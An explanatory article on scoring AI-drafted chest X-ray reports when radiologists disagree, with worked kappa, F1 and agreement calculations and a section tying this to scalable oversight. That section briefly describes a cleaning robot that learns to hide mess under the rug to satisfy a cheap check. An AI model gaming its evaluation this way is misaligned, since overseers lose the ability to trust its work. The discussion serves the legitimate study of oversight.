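# Grading AI-written radiology reports when radiologists disagree, and what it shows about scalable oversight

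## What a radiology report is and how AI-written ones are graded

A radiology report records what an X-ray or scan shows and what it probably means for the patient. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical imaging, write these reports, and AI systems can now draft them from the images. Researchers usually grade each AI draft by how closely it matches the report that a single radiologist wrote about the same images. This works if that radiologist was right and most others would have written much the same report, but neither is safe to assume.

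In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023) tested an AI model on 500 emergency X-rays. For one patient's chest X-ray, taken at night, a teleradiologist reading remotely reported that opacities in the lungs (areas that look whiter than they should) had worsened since the previous film. The hospital's own radiologist later read the same images and described the opacities as "persistent". The AI model's draft agreed with the teleradiologist, and so did the emergency physicians who rated the reports without knowing where each had come from.

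It is hard to say who was right. The raters were not radiologists, and the hospital radiologist, who was reviewing the teleradiologist's preliminary report, may have departed from it on purpose. But Huang and colleagues used the hospital radiologist's report as the standard when they calculated how reliably the model distinguished abnormal films from normal ones. A grader who applied that standard to every statement in the draft would mark "worsened" as an error.

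### The parts of a report and the people who read it

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a format that most hospital reports roughly follow. The report gives relevant clinical information, such as the fever and cough that prompted the examination, often under the heading "indication". The findings section then describes what the images show and compares them with any earlier examinations. Each observation is called a finding, and it can be positive, such as "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), or negative, such as "no pneumothorax" (no air in the space around the lung). Unless the report is brief, it ends with an impression, which gives the radiologist's diagnosis or a short list of possible ones, and any recommended follow-up.

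Professional bodies describe the purpose of a radiology report differently. According to *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of international guidelines, the Hong Kong college treats the report as the legal record of the examination, while Britain's Royal College of Radiologists wants an accurate interpretation in a form that prompts appropriate care. These aims can conflict, since a complete record would include all healed rib fractures, which a radiologist writing for a busy ward doctor might reasonably leave out.

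The main readers of a radiology report are the doctors who ordered the examination, although the American College of Radiology also recommends making every report readily available to the patient. Many doctors do not read the whole report. Reda, Hashem and colleagues (2020), in *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports*, surveyed 107 physicians, of whom 56.1% read the entire report, 37.4% read the conclusion and scanned the rest, and 6.5% read only the conclusion. More than a third admitted to at least one medical error that a more careful reading would have prevented. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 71.9% of 146 clinicians agreed that they read the whole report, and 19.9% agreed that they read only the closing comments.

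An error in the impression therefore reaches more readers than the same error in the middle of the findings. Yet research on AI drafts concentrates on the findings. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ReXrank, a public leaderboard for report-writing models, ranked 29 models on writing the findings section and only nine on writing findings and impression together.

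### One routine report as the answer key

The standard source of reports to grade against is MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 65,379 patients of the hospital's emergency department. The images form 227,835 studies, each a set of images with a single report. Practising radiologists dictated the reports during ordinary clinical work, not as answer keys.

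To grade a model, researchers set aside some of the studies (3,269 in the official MIMIC-CXR test set that Jeong and colleagues use) and have the model write a report for each. The radiologist's text is the reference report, and the model's is the candidate report. A metric is an automatic procedure that scores each pair. It might count shared words, match up findings or ask a language model to list the errors. Researchers then rank models by their average score over the test set.

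The radiologist and the model often work from different information. At Beth Israel the radiologist had a short clinical summary and the patient's earlier images on screen. Jeong and colleagues, like many others, give their models only the current examination. According to *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than 67% of MIMIC-CXR patients had several examinations, and models without access to earlier studies often invent comparisons with them. If the reference report reads "unchanged since yesterday", such a model is graded on information it was not given.

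Newer datasets are somewhat tidier. In *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, 134 radiologists all filled in the same structured template, which narrows the range of wording. But the reports still come from routine work and can contain misreadings that a template cannot correct.

### Seen, interpreted, written up

Two reports on the same images can differ because the radiologists saw different things, interpreted the same thing differently, or wrote up the same conclusion in different ways.

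An example of the first kind comes from *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a study of MAIRA-X, a report-writing model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. One X-ray showed a new central venous catheter, a line that runs into the large veins near the heart. The model's draft placed the catheter's tip in the upper part of the superior vena cava. Three radiologists reviewed the draft. One accepted it, another changed the tip's location to the right brachiocephalic vein, and the third wrote that the catheter looped into the right internal jugular vein, in the neck. Both radiologists who made changes rated the draft's error as critical. The tip can be in only one place, so at least two of the three radiologists were wrong.

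In a disagreement of interpretation, two readers see the same thing, such as a white patch at the base of a lung, but one calls it pneumonia and the other calls it atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Interpretation depends heavily on context. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a report of "decreased pulmonary edema" (less fluid in the lungs) on a film that other radiologists, who had only the image, labelled as free of edema. The reporting radiologist evidently knew of an earlier film or report and used it to interpret a faint appearance on the new film. Some researchers score observation and interpretation separately. In the British trial *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, thoracic radiologists gave each disputed report a mark for each.

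The third source of difference is reporting practice, meaning how a radiologist words and orders a report and how much detail they include. Jeong and colleagues divide these differences into four categories. Organisation is whether the report uses a template or free prose, and which section each statement goes in. Completeness is whether the radiologist lists every normal structure or only the abnormalities that matter. Granularity is how specific the findings are, such as "cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" or "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart). Language includes synonyms, hedges and the phrasing of negatives.

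Omissions are hard to grade because a reference report reads the same whether the radiologist overlooked an enlarged heart or saw it and thought it not worth mentioning. Jain and colleagues asked a radiologist to re-examine images and reports that seemed to conflict, and found both kinds of omission. In one case, the radiologist had missed a pleural effusion. In another, from intensive care, the radiologist had not mentioned an enlarged heart because it had no clinical relevance for such patients. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labelled 1,000 chest X-rays and another labelled the matching reports. The first group marked 121 enlarged hearts and the second 37. Two experts reviewed a selection of the conflicts across all types of abnormality and attributed the overwhelming majority to the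 reporting radiologist leaving out findings that called for no action. A metric that compares only the two texts cannot distinguish these omissions from missed findings, and it will penalise a candidate report for mentioning a real enlarged heart that the reference omits.

The three sources are sometimes hard to tell apart. "Possible small right pleural effusion" may reflect a blurred image, a radiologist's uncertain judgement or a cautious writing style. Later sections still treat them separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, rewriting every reference report in a uniform style would remove differences in wording but would not add an effusion that the radiologist missed.

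### Measuring a match, and measuring agreement

Many metrics report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the candidate's findings that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's findings that also appear in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If the reference has five findings, the candidate has four, and three appear in both, precision is 3/4 = 0.75, recall is 3/5 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

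The same reports can get different F1 scores depending on how findings are averaged and how normal films are handled. Micro-averaging pools the counts for all findings, so common ones dominate, while macro-averaging computes F1 for each finding and gives rare ones equal weight. On the same MIMIC-CXR test reports and the same 14 labels, MAIRA-X scores 64.1 out of 100 with micro-averaging and 47.2 with macro-averaging. If neither report in a pair contains a positive finding, F1 is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) assigns such pairs a perfect 1 for one metric and treats undefined scores as missing for another.

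Agreement between readers needs a correction for luck, since two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, for two readers, makes that correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two readers would agree if their answers were unrelated but each kept the same overall rates of yes and no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers each report an effusion on 50 of 100 films and agree on 90 films. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

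Now suppose the finding is rare. Each reader reports it on only 10 of the 100 films, and they again agree on 90. Because both say no most of the time, chance agreement is already 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The readers still disagree on ten films, but those disagreements now take up more than half of the 0.18 left above chance agreement. A low kappa for a rare finding is therefore weak evidence of careless reading unless the raw agreement is reported with it. Kappa is undefined when every label falls in a single category, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. *TransXplainRRG* (2026), a study of another report-writing model, gives no kappa for one of its safety ratings because its two radiologists assigned identical labels.

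Two findings can also have similar F1 scores but different kappas. Jain and colleagues compared labels that a radiologist took from reports with labels that other radiologists took from the images. With doubtful labels resolved in favour of agreement, pleural effusion had an F1 of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.61, while lung opacity had an F1 of 0.69 and a kappa of 0.41. More than half of the films showed lung opacity, so labels could easily match by chance, and F1, unlike kappa, does not correct for that.

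Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers. It uses the same formula, but observed agreement is the share of reader pairs that agree on a film, averaged over films. Chance agreement is calculated from all the readers' pooled answers. If three readers judge four films and the votes for "effusion" are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average pairwise agreement is 0.67, chance agreement is 0.50, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33.

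Kendall's tau-b measures how closely a metric's ranking of reports matches the radiologists' ranking. For each pair of reports, it checks whether the two rankings agree on the order (a concordant pair) or conflict (a discordant pair).

τ-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs not tied on the first measure × pairs not tied on the second)

Tau-b's denominator adjusts for ties, which are frequent when radiologists count errors in small whole numbers. Suppose radiologists find 0, 1, 1 and 3 errors in four reports, and a metric scores the same reports 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. Of the six pairs, four are concordant, one is discordant and one is tied on errors, so tau-b is 3/√(5 × 6) = 0.55. Tau-b runs from −1, a complete reversal, to 1. Some reader studies, including those by Huang and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues, report Kendall's W instead. W measures how similarly several raters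 rank the same items, runs from 0 to 1, and is not interchangeable with tau-b.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means methods for checking AI work that people cannot reliably or affordably check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans offices. Its owner wants it to earn a high mark from someone who has spent a few hours inspecting the result. That inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so the robot learns from simpler signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may learn to push the mess under the rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat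 and colleagues, 2026) raises both concerns, warning that human feedback may become unreliable or too costly to obtain.

Grading radiology reports raises part of that problem. A radiologist with the images and enough time can still correct a draft, but checking every draft this way is impractical. The draft with the disputed catheter has ten short sentences and makes about fifteen claims, on tubes, clips, a pacemaker, fluid and collapsed lung. Any of them could be wrong, and some errors would matter far more than others. For *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, two radiologists went back to the images of 97 studies and gave every report, including the original radiologist's, 24 labels. Running nine models on the MIMIC-CXR test set would produce more than 29,000 drafts. Comparing each draft with a reference report is the practical substitute,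 like looking for visible dirt instead of doing a full inspection.

Radiology adds doubt about the experts' judgment. Bowman and colleagues propose experiments in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model and experts judge the result at the end. They treat the experts' verdict as the upper limit on the quality of supervision. In their first trial, they replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. A chest X-ray has no answer key, and the radiologists who would have to supply one disagreed about the same catheter tip, placing it in three different veins.

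## How much radiologists disagree about the same images

Disagreements like the one over the catheter tip are common. Published rates range from about 2% of examinations to more than 40%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the cases, what the second radiologist knew and which differences the researchers counted. Most of the evidence predates AI drafting, and more of it concerns cross-sectional scans (CT and MRI) than chest X-rays. It is still directly relevant to how different a reference report might have been if another radiologist had written it.

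### One patient, ten reports

*Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers* (2017) compared ten reports on the same patient, a 63-year-old woman with low back pain and nerve symptoms in her right leg. She had an MRI scan of her lower spine at ten different centres within three weeks. The reports contained 49 distinct findings, each a particular abnormality at a particular level of the spine. No finding appeared in all ten reports, one appeared in nine, and 16 appeared in only one. Agreement between the reports was not far above chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.20).

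The researchers also counted errors. The woman had extra scans immediately before and after the other ten. Two of the researchers, both specialist spine radiologists, read these extra scans independently and then agreed on a diagnosis. On average, a centre's report missed 10.9 of 25 findings (43.6%) and added 1.6 that the specialists did not accept.

The lack of overlap is better established than the miss rate. A spine is unlikely to change much in three weeks, although each centre used its own scanner, so some differences may come from the images rather than the reading. The miss rate depends on the judgement of two specialists who expected from the outset to find many errors. Every omission also counts as a miss, even if the radiologist saw slight wear in a disc and thought it too ordinary to mention. A single patient can show that reports sometimes diverge this far when there are many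 minor abnormalities to choose from, but not how often they do.

### Reading routine scans twice

In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015) had two neuroradiologists report the same images. At a Montreal teaching hospital, they returned 119 head scans to the next day's routine work, where a second neuroradiologist reported each as if it were new. The eight radiologists knew a study was under way but could not tell which scans belonged to it, and the second reader could not see the first report. One of the researchers then compared the two reports on each patient.

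| What the researchers compared | Reports agreed | One report omitted it, or the two conflicted | Same finding, different place or severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically pertinent findings | 75.6% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Incidental findings | 65.5% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Answer to the referring doctor's question (98 patients) | 86.7% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Further tests recommended | 86.6% | 13.4% | not applicable |

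The radiologists agreed very well on whether a scan showed anything clinically pertinent, with a kappa of 0.86. This is compatible with the lower figures in the table, because two radiologists who both mention a brain tumour agree that the scan is abnormal, even if one thinks the tumour has grown and the other calls it stable.

Pertinent findings were missing or in conflict in 18 cases. Ten of these concerned whether a known condition had changed or come back, such as a growing tumour or fresh bleeding around the brain. In another five, one radiologist did not mention the finding, and may have missed it or decided it was not worth including. Radiologists agreed less about incidental findings, such as old strokes or chronic sinusitis, which left even more room for deciding what to include.

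Guérin and colleagues had expected a discrepancy rate of about 5%, close to the 3–6% that hospitals typically find in peer review, when one radiologist checks another's finished report. They think the rate they found was higher mainly because their second readers had not seen the first report. In a meta-analysis they cite, second readers of CT scans recorded major discrepancies in 2.0% of cases when they knew what the first report contained and in 12.1% when they did not, although the second estimate is imprecise (4.4% to 29.4%). A radiologist who starts from a colleague's report may stop searching too soon or give the colleague the benefit of the doubt.

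Studies of second opinions, which hospitals often seek when a patient arrives with scans from elsewhere, report higher rates of disagreement. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Yee, 2018) describes a meta-analysis by Andrew Rosenkrantz and colleagues of 12,676 second readings from 29 studies. The second radiologist disagreed with the first in 32.2% of cases, and the new reading changed the patient's management in 18.6%. Disagreement ranged from 19.7% for trauma scans to 43.8% for body scans. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* reports disagreement rates of about 12% to 50% when sub-specialists reread abdominal scans.

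These rates probably overstate how often two similar radiologists would differ on an ordinary case. The second reader is often a specialist checking a generalist, and many of the patients have cancer or another condition that is hard to assess. The rate is lower when a hospital re-reads every case. According to Radiology Business' *Emergency overreads change care for 92% of patients with discrepant outside reports*, emergency radiologists at UW Medicine in Washington State re-read the CT and MRI scans of every emergency patient transferred to them. They disagreed with the original report in 669 of 5,834 cases, or about 12%, and care changed for 92% of the patients concerned.

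### The same radiologist, months apart

Some of the variation in radiology reports comes from radiologists disagreeing with their own earlier readings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital, published by Abujudeh and colleagues in 2010. Three experienced abdominal radiologists re-read 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had written half of those reports themselves, and someone else had written the other half. They had major disagreements with 32% of their own reports and 26% of the others.

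The experiment is too small to show that radiologists agree with their colleagues more than with themselves, which would be a strange result. Even if each of the three re-read all 60 scans, giving 90 readings on each side, a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. Still, much of the disagreement among these radiologists seems to have come from what a person happened to notice, or how they weighed it, on a particular day. The figures suggest that fixed differences in training or opinion were not the main source.

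*Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists* (Al-Khawari, Athyal and colleagues, 2010) found that radiologists disagreed more with each other than with their own earlier readings. Four radiologists in Kuwait each read lung CT scans of 65 patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease that can damage the lungs, and read them again at least six months later. Each radiologist's two readings conflicted for between 11 and 21 of the patients. The average kappa was 0.68 between a radiologist's own two readings and about 0.55 between different radiologists. This comparison is rough because the published kappas for repeat readings are higher than the counts of conflicting readings would produce if the radiologists were only choosing between normal and abnormal. The least consistent radiologist, who worked mainly on MRI and rarely read chest scans, also tended to agree least with the others.

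Choosing a better radiologist to write the reference reports would help only up to a point, because the same radiologist might write a different report for the same images a few months later.

### Presence, severity and what to do next

Two radiologists can disagree about whether an abnormality is there, how bad it is or what the patient's doctor should do about it. Recent evidence on the first kind of disagreement comes from REVEAL-CXR, a chest X-ray benchmark from the Radiological Society of North America (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026, *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*). Language models extracted the abnormal findings from the original reports on 1,000 X-rays and matched them to 12 labels, such as pleural effusion and lung nodule. Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions then checked the labels against the images,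 three to each X-ray. They could choose "Agree all", "Agree mostly" or "Disagree". At least two of the three chose "Agree all" for only 381 X-rays.

That figure measures disagreement with the suggested labels, not disagreement among the radiologists. If all three radiologists spotted the same wrong label, the X-ray would fall outside the 381 even though they agreed with one another. The wrong label might have come from the original report or from either of the two language models that processed it. Wei and colleagues also had to count "Agree mostly" as disagreement, because the radiologists had not used the two lower options consistently.

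A better guide to agreement among the radiologists is how closely each one matched the majority of the three. On whether to accept the whole set of labels, kappa was 0.622. Even this overstates their agreement, because each radiologist's own vote counts toward the majority, and at least two of the three must always match it. Kappa exceeded 0.7 for nine of the 12 individual findings, but was only 0.484 for airspace opacity, a white area where fluid or other material has filled the air spaces of the lung. Airspace opacity was also the most common finding in the finished benchmark, so the weak agreement affects a large share of chest X-rays.

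*Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score* (Jensen, Marandi and colleagues, 2026) studied patients admitted to a Danish hospital with Covid-19 and also found moderate agreement on severity. To calculate an MBrixia score, a radiologist divides the lungs into 12 zones and gives each zone 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 36. Three radiologists scored the same 86 X-rays and reached a weighted kappa of 0.48. Weighting gives partial credit for near misses, so scores of 12 and 13 lower kappa less than scores of 12 and 20. The two more experienced radiologists agreed with each other somewhat better than either did with the trainee, though the difference could be chance. The gaps between the radiologists' scores also tended to widen as the scores rose, so they seem to have been least consistent on the X-rays that looked most severe.

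The scores varied a good deal from one radiologist to the next, but they still tracked how ill patients were. Among 251 patients with an X-ray from around the time of admission, those who scored 19 to 27 died within 90 days at about three times the rate of those who scored 0 to 9, after adjustment for age, sex and other health problems.

The radiologist's recommendation has the most direct effect on care. In *Application of computer-aided detection for NCCN-based follow-up recommendation in subsolid nodules* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), two chest radiologists and three trainees read 60 lung-screening CT scans, each showing a subsolid nodule, a small hazy spot that may be an early cancer. The readers had a printed copy of the same American guideline, and for each patient they chose between immediate investigation and a repeat scan in 3, 6 or 12 months. Five readers make ten pairs, which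 gives 600 paired readings across the 60 scans. The two readers recommended different follow-up in 234 of these (39.0%), and their recommendations were at least six months apart in 27.5%. In 4.8%, one reader recommended waiting a year while the other wanted a scan within three months or immediate investigation.

Most of these differences came from how the readers interpreted the image, not how they applied the guideline. In 62 of the 234 conflicts, the two readers had based their advice on different nodules. In the other 172, they had chosen the same nodule but measured it differently or disagreed about its type. For one patient, all five readers picked out the same spot in the upper left lung. Three thought it was partly solid and recommended another scan in three or six months. The other two saw only haze, for which the guideline allowed waiting a year. The guideline sets a sharp cutoff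 where appearance changes gradually, so a small disagreement about how the spot looked led to a large disagreement about care.

When the same readers repeated the task two weeks later with software that detected, classified and measured the nodules, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.437 to 0.623, and conflicts of six months or more fell from 27.5% to 15.8%. Shared measurements evidently improve agreement, though some of the improvement might come from five readers relying on the same suggestion.

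Radiologists can also disagree about what to do next, even when there is no doubt about what the scan shows. Pamela Johnson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave 27 radiologists written descriptions of 12 incidental findings on CT and asked how they would handle each one. At least 70% of the radiologists chose the same answer for only six of the 12, and they were not unanimous on any (Medical Xpress, 2011). Colleagues at the same institution disagreed too. AuntMinnie's *Incidental findings on CT spark disagreement* reports that only 32% chose the most popular answer for a two-centimetre cyst in the pancreas, which was to recommend an MRI scan. Radiologists with at least ten years' experience were no closer to agreement, at 31%. Guidelines have changed since 2011, so these percentages may be out of date.

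A Norwegian study of double reading found a similar pattern in routine practice. Its lead researcher, Lauritzen, said in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* that second readers made changes of intermediate importance to 10% of reports. These changes would not alter the diagnosis or treatment but could affect follow-up or further tests. Lauritzen attributed them mostly to differences in judgement, and less to clear errors and missed findings.

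In these studies, agreement did not fall steadily from the presence of a finding to its severity to the recommendation. The radiologists in Montreal agreed more often on further tests than on pertinent findings. That may be because many outpatients need no further test, and two reports that recommend nothing count as agreeing. Wu and colleagues studied nodules that all needed some decision about timing, so their readers had no such easy cases.

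### Why the figures vary so much

The choice of cases can change a disagreement rate severalfold. If two radiologists disagree on 30% of abnormal X-rays and 2% of normal ones, they will disagree on 16% of X-rays in a research set where half are abnormal, but on 4.8% in a clinic where one in ten is abnormal. Most of the studies above over-represent difficult cases. Wu and colleagues selected scans so that all four follow-up categories were well represented, and 29 of their 60 patients had lung cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Every X-ray that Wei and colleagues sampled had at least one suggested abnormality, and most had two or more.

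Selecting images for a benchmark can also remove disagreement. Wei and colleagues chose the 200 X-rays in their final benchmark only from the 381 for which at least two radiologists had accepted all the labels. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but a good score is little evidence of how well an AI system handles images that radiologists disagree about.

A rare finding can have a low kappa despite high raw agreement, but it doesn't have to. In REVEAL-CXR, the highest kappa, 0.809, was for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), one of the rarest labels in the final set. A large hernia is fairly distinctive, whereas airspace opacity has blurred edges and many causes. Kappa estimates are less certain for rare findings, and the confidence interval for hiatal hernia ran from 0.688 to 0.902.

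The threshold for counting a difference matters at least as much. In an X-ray study by Robinson and colleagues, cited by Guérin and colleagues, three radiologists agreed on 61% of chest films and 51% of abdominal films. Brady puts the rate of major disagreement between two readers of Robinson's emergency X-rays at only 5–9%. Robinson's agreement figures are closer to what a metric measures if it penalises every difference between two reports, while a doctor deciding on treatment may care mainly about major disagreements.

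Missing clinical information is another plausible cause of disagreement, because research readers often have only the images. Wei and colleagues lacked full details of their patients' conditions, and Jensen and colleagues hid the referral text from their readers. But the average effect may be small. Brady summarises an experiment by Tudor and colleagues in which five experienced radiologists read a set of X-rays without clinical information and again five months later with it. Their mean accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, and their agreement improved modestly. Context can still decide an individual case, as it did for the "decreased pulmonary edema" that other radiologists could not see. But the Montreal radiologists produced conflicting reports even under normal clinical conditions, so giving every reader the patient's history would not eliminate disagreement.

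### Who was right, and did it matter?

Comparing two reports can show that they differ but not which is correct, so researchers usually turn to another radiologist. For the woman with ten MRI reports, two spine specialists supplied the answers treated as correct. Their agreement makes those answers more credible, but they could have shared a mistake. In Rosenkrantz's meta-analysis, the second reading was the accurate one in 90.5% of the cases where the two readings differed. This is good evidence that specialist review is worthwhile, but it doesn't mean that a randomly chosen second radiologist would be right nine times out of ten.

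Tissue from a biopsy or operation gives a firmer answer and can settle part of the disagreement, but Brady notes that it is not commonly used to decide whether a radiologist made an error. Wu and colleagues had laboratory confirmation for all 29 cancers, 23 of which appeared as partly solid nodules. In about one in six of the unaided readings of those 23, the reader recommended waiting a year for the next scan, which looks too long given that the nodules were cancer.

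An abnormality is easier to see once someone knows it is there. Brady cites a study by Harvey and colleagues of women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms had not led to a diagnosis. Radiologists who re-read those mammograms found signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. A reviewer who used the second figure to judge the original radiologists would blame them for missing many signs that an equally careful colleague would also have missed. For this reason, Brady prefers "discrepancy" to "error" for many disagreements.

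Harm to patients is even harder to establish. Guérin and colleagues judged that most of the discrepancies they found made little difference to care, but they did not follow the patients to check. At UW Medicine the second reading usually did change care, which is a stronger result, but it does not show that patients did better. Tagliafico, Belgioia and colleagues (2020), in *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, compared specialists' readings with the original reports on 70 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer that can make holes in bone. The specialists found clinically important bone damage in 14 patients whose original reports had not mentioned it. Tagliafico and colleagues could not test whether the omissions had affected survival, because there were so few patients and other factors affected their prognosis.

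## What a score can mean when the reference may be wrong

Since radiologists disagree this often, some of the reports used as answer keys must contain mistakes. An AI report's score therefore depends on the radiologist's accuracy as well as the AI's, and on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. The effect is easiest to calculate for a finding that is either present or absent.

### The limit for one yes/no finding

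Suppose the reference report is right about pleural effusion with probability a, and the AI is right with probability b. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question must match. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, then:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the reference is a radiologist's yes-or-no answer for each film, and it is right 90% of the time. An AI that is equally accurate but makes its errors independently agrees with the reference on 82% of films (both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%). A perfect AI scores only 90%, because it is marked wrong whenever the radiologist was wrong. An AI that always gives the radiologist's answer scores 100%, even though it is right on only 90% of films.

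A poor reference also shrinks the differences between AI systems' scores. If the reference is right with probability a, each percentage point of AI accuracy raises expected agreement by 2a − 1 points. With a reference that is right 90% of the time, AIs with accuracies of 80% and 90% score 0.74 and 0.82. With a reference that is right 60% of the time, the same two AIs score 0.56 and 0.58. Detecting a gap that small would take a very large test set.

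Anyone who knew a could calculate the AI's true accuracy from the score. Usually nobody knows a, but disagreement between readers gives some information about it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts by observing that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be fully correct. On a yes/no finding, exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so two radiologists who disagree on 18 films out of 100 have made at least 18 errors between them. Agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, since two radiologists who never disagree could be making all the same mistakes.

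Whole reports are harder to match than single findings. If a report covers ten findings, and the AI and the reference agree on each independently with probability 0.82, they agree on all ten in about 14% of reports (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14). Even a perfect AI would match a 90%-accurate reference on all ten findings in only about 35% of reports.

Findings in the same report are not independent, though. A blurred film raises the chance of mistakes about the heart, the lungs and the pleura, so mismatches cluster in fewer reports. Average agreement per finding would still be 0.82, but more reports would match completely. In the extreme case, where either all ten findings in a report match or none do, the share of reports that match completely would be 0.82 instead of 0.14.

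### Shared mistakes

Correlation between the AI's errors and the radiologist's errors matters more, because it changes the average score itself. If w is the probability that both are wrong about the same finding, the general formula is:

agreement = a + b − 1 + 2w

Suppose the radiologist and the AI are both right on 80 easy films and both guess on 20 hard ones. Each is right on about 90 films. They agree on the 80 easy films and, by luck, on about ten of the hard ones, so the AI scores about 0.90, rather than the 0.82 expected if their errors were spread independently across all the films. A perfect AI would also score about 0.90, because it would match the radiologist's guesses only half the time. We therefore can't tell from the score whether an AI reads the hard films correctly or guesses.

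This kind of shared difficulty seems common. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined studies in which people and language models labelled the same texts. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts where people disagreed with one another, and the models also disagreed more with one another on those texts.

An AI can also learn radiologists' mistakes and habits from its training data. Olatunji and colleagues studied reports that omit enlarged hearts needing no action. A model trained on such reports would probably learn to omit these findings too, and would then match the reference reports better than a model that mentioned every enlarged heart. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, warns more generally that a model may appear accurate because it reproduces historical clinical bias instead of detecting disease.

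### Where five radiologists agree, and where they split

When several readers assess each image, researchers can at least see which answers are doubtful. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the score an expert should expect when the reference is a panel's majority answer. They write p for the share of the panel that gave that answer, so a 3–2 split has p = 0.6. They assume that another, similarly trained expert would give the majority answer with probability p, and that the label on one image does not affect the label on the next. The expert's expected accuracy is then p.

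If experts split 3–2 on each of 100 images, a typical expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of them. If nine in ten experts agree on each image, the chance is 99%. A low score may therefore mean only that experts disagree on the questions.

Expected F1 depends as well on m, the share of images on which the majority answer is positive:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

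Suppose the majority labels 100 of 1,000 films positive, and an expert agrees with 90% of the positive labels and 90% of the negative ones. The expert flags 90 of the 100 positives but also 90 of the 900 negatives. Accuracy is 0.90, but precision is 0.50 and F1 is 0.64. If only 1% of the films were positive, F1 would drop to 0.15 at the same rate of agreement.

Elangovan and colleagues tested these predictions on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently labelled each of its 500 test X-rays, and their majority answer was the reference. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays, which gave a human score that did not come from the panel. The researchers asked four general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI whether each patient had each of nine findings.

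The predictions were fairly close. The three extra radiologists averaged 63% accuracy where the panel had split 3–2, compared with a predicted 60%, and 95% where it was unanimous. The table compares these radiologists with one of the models, Gemini 3, on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding and panel vote | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
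|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Cardiomegaly, 4–1 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Cardiomegaly, 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Cardiomegaly, all | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Support devices, 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Support devices, 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
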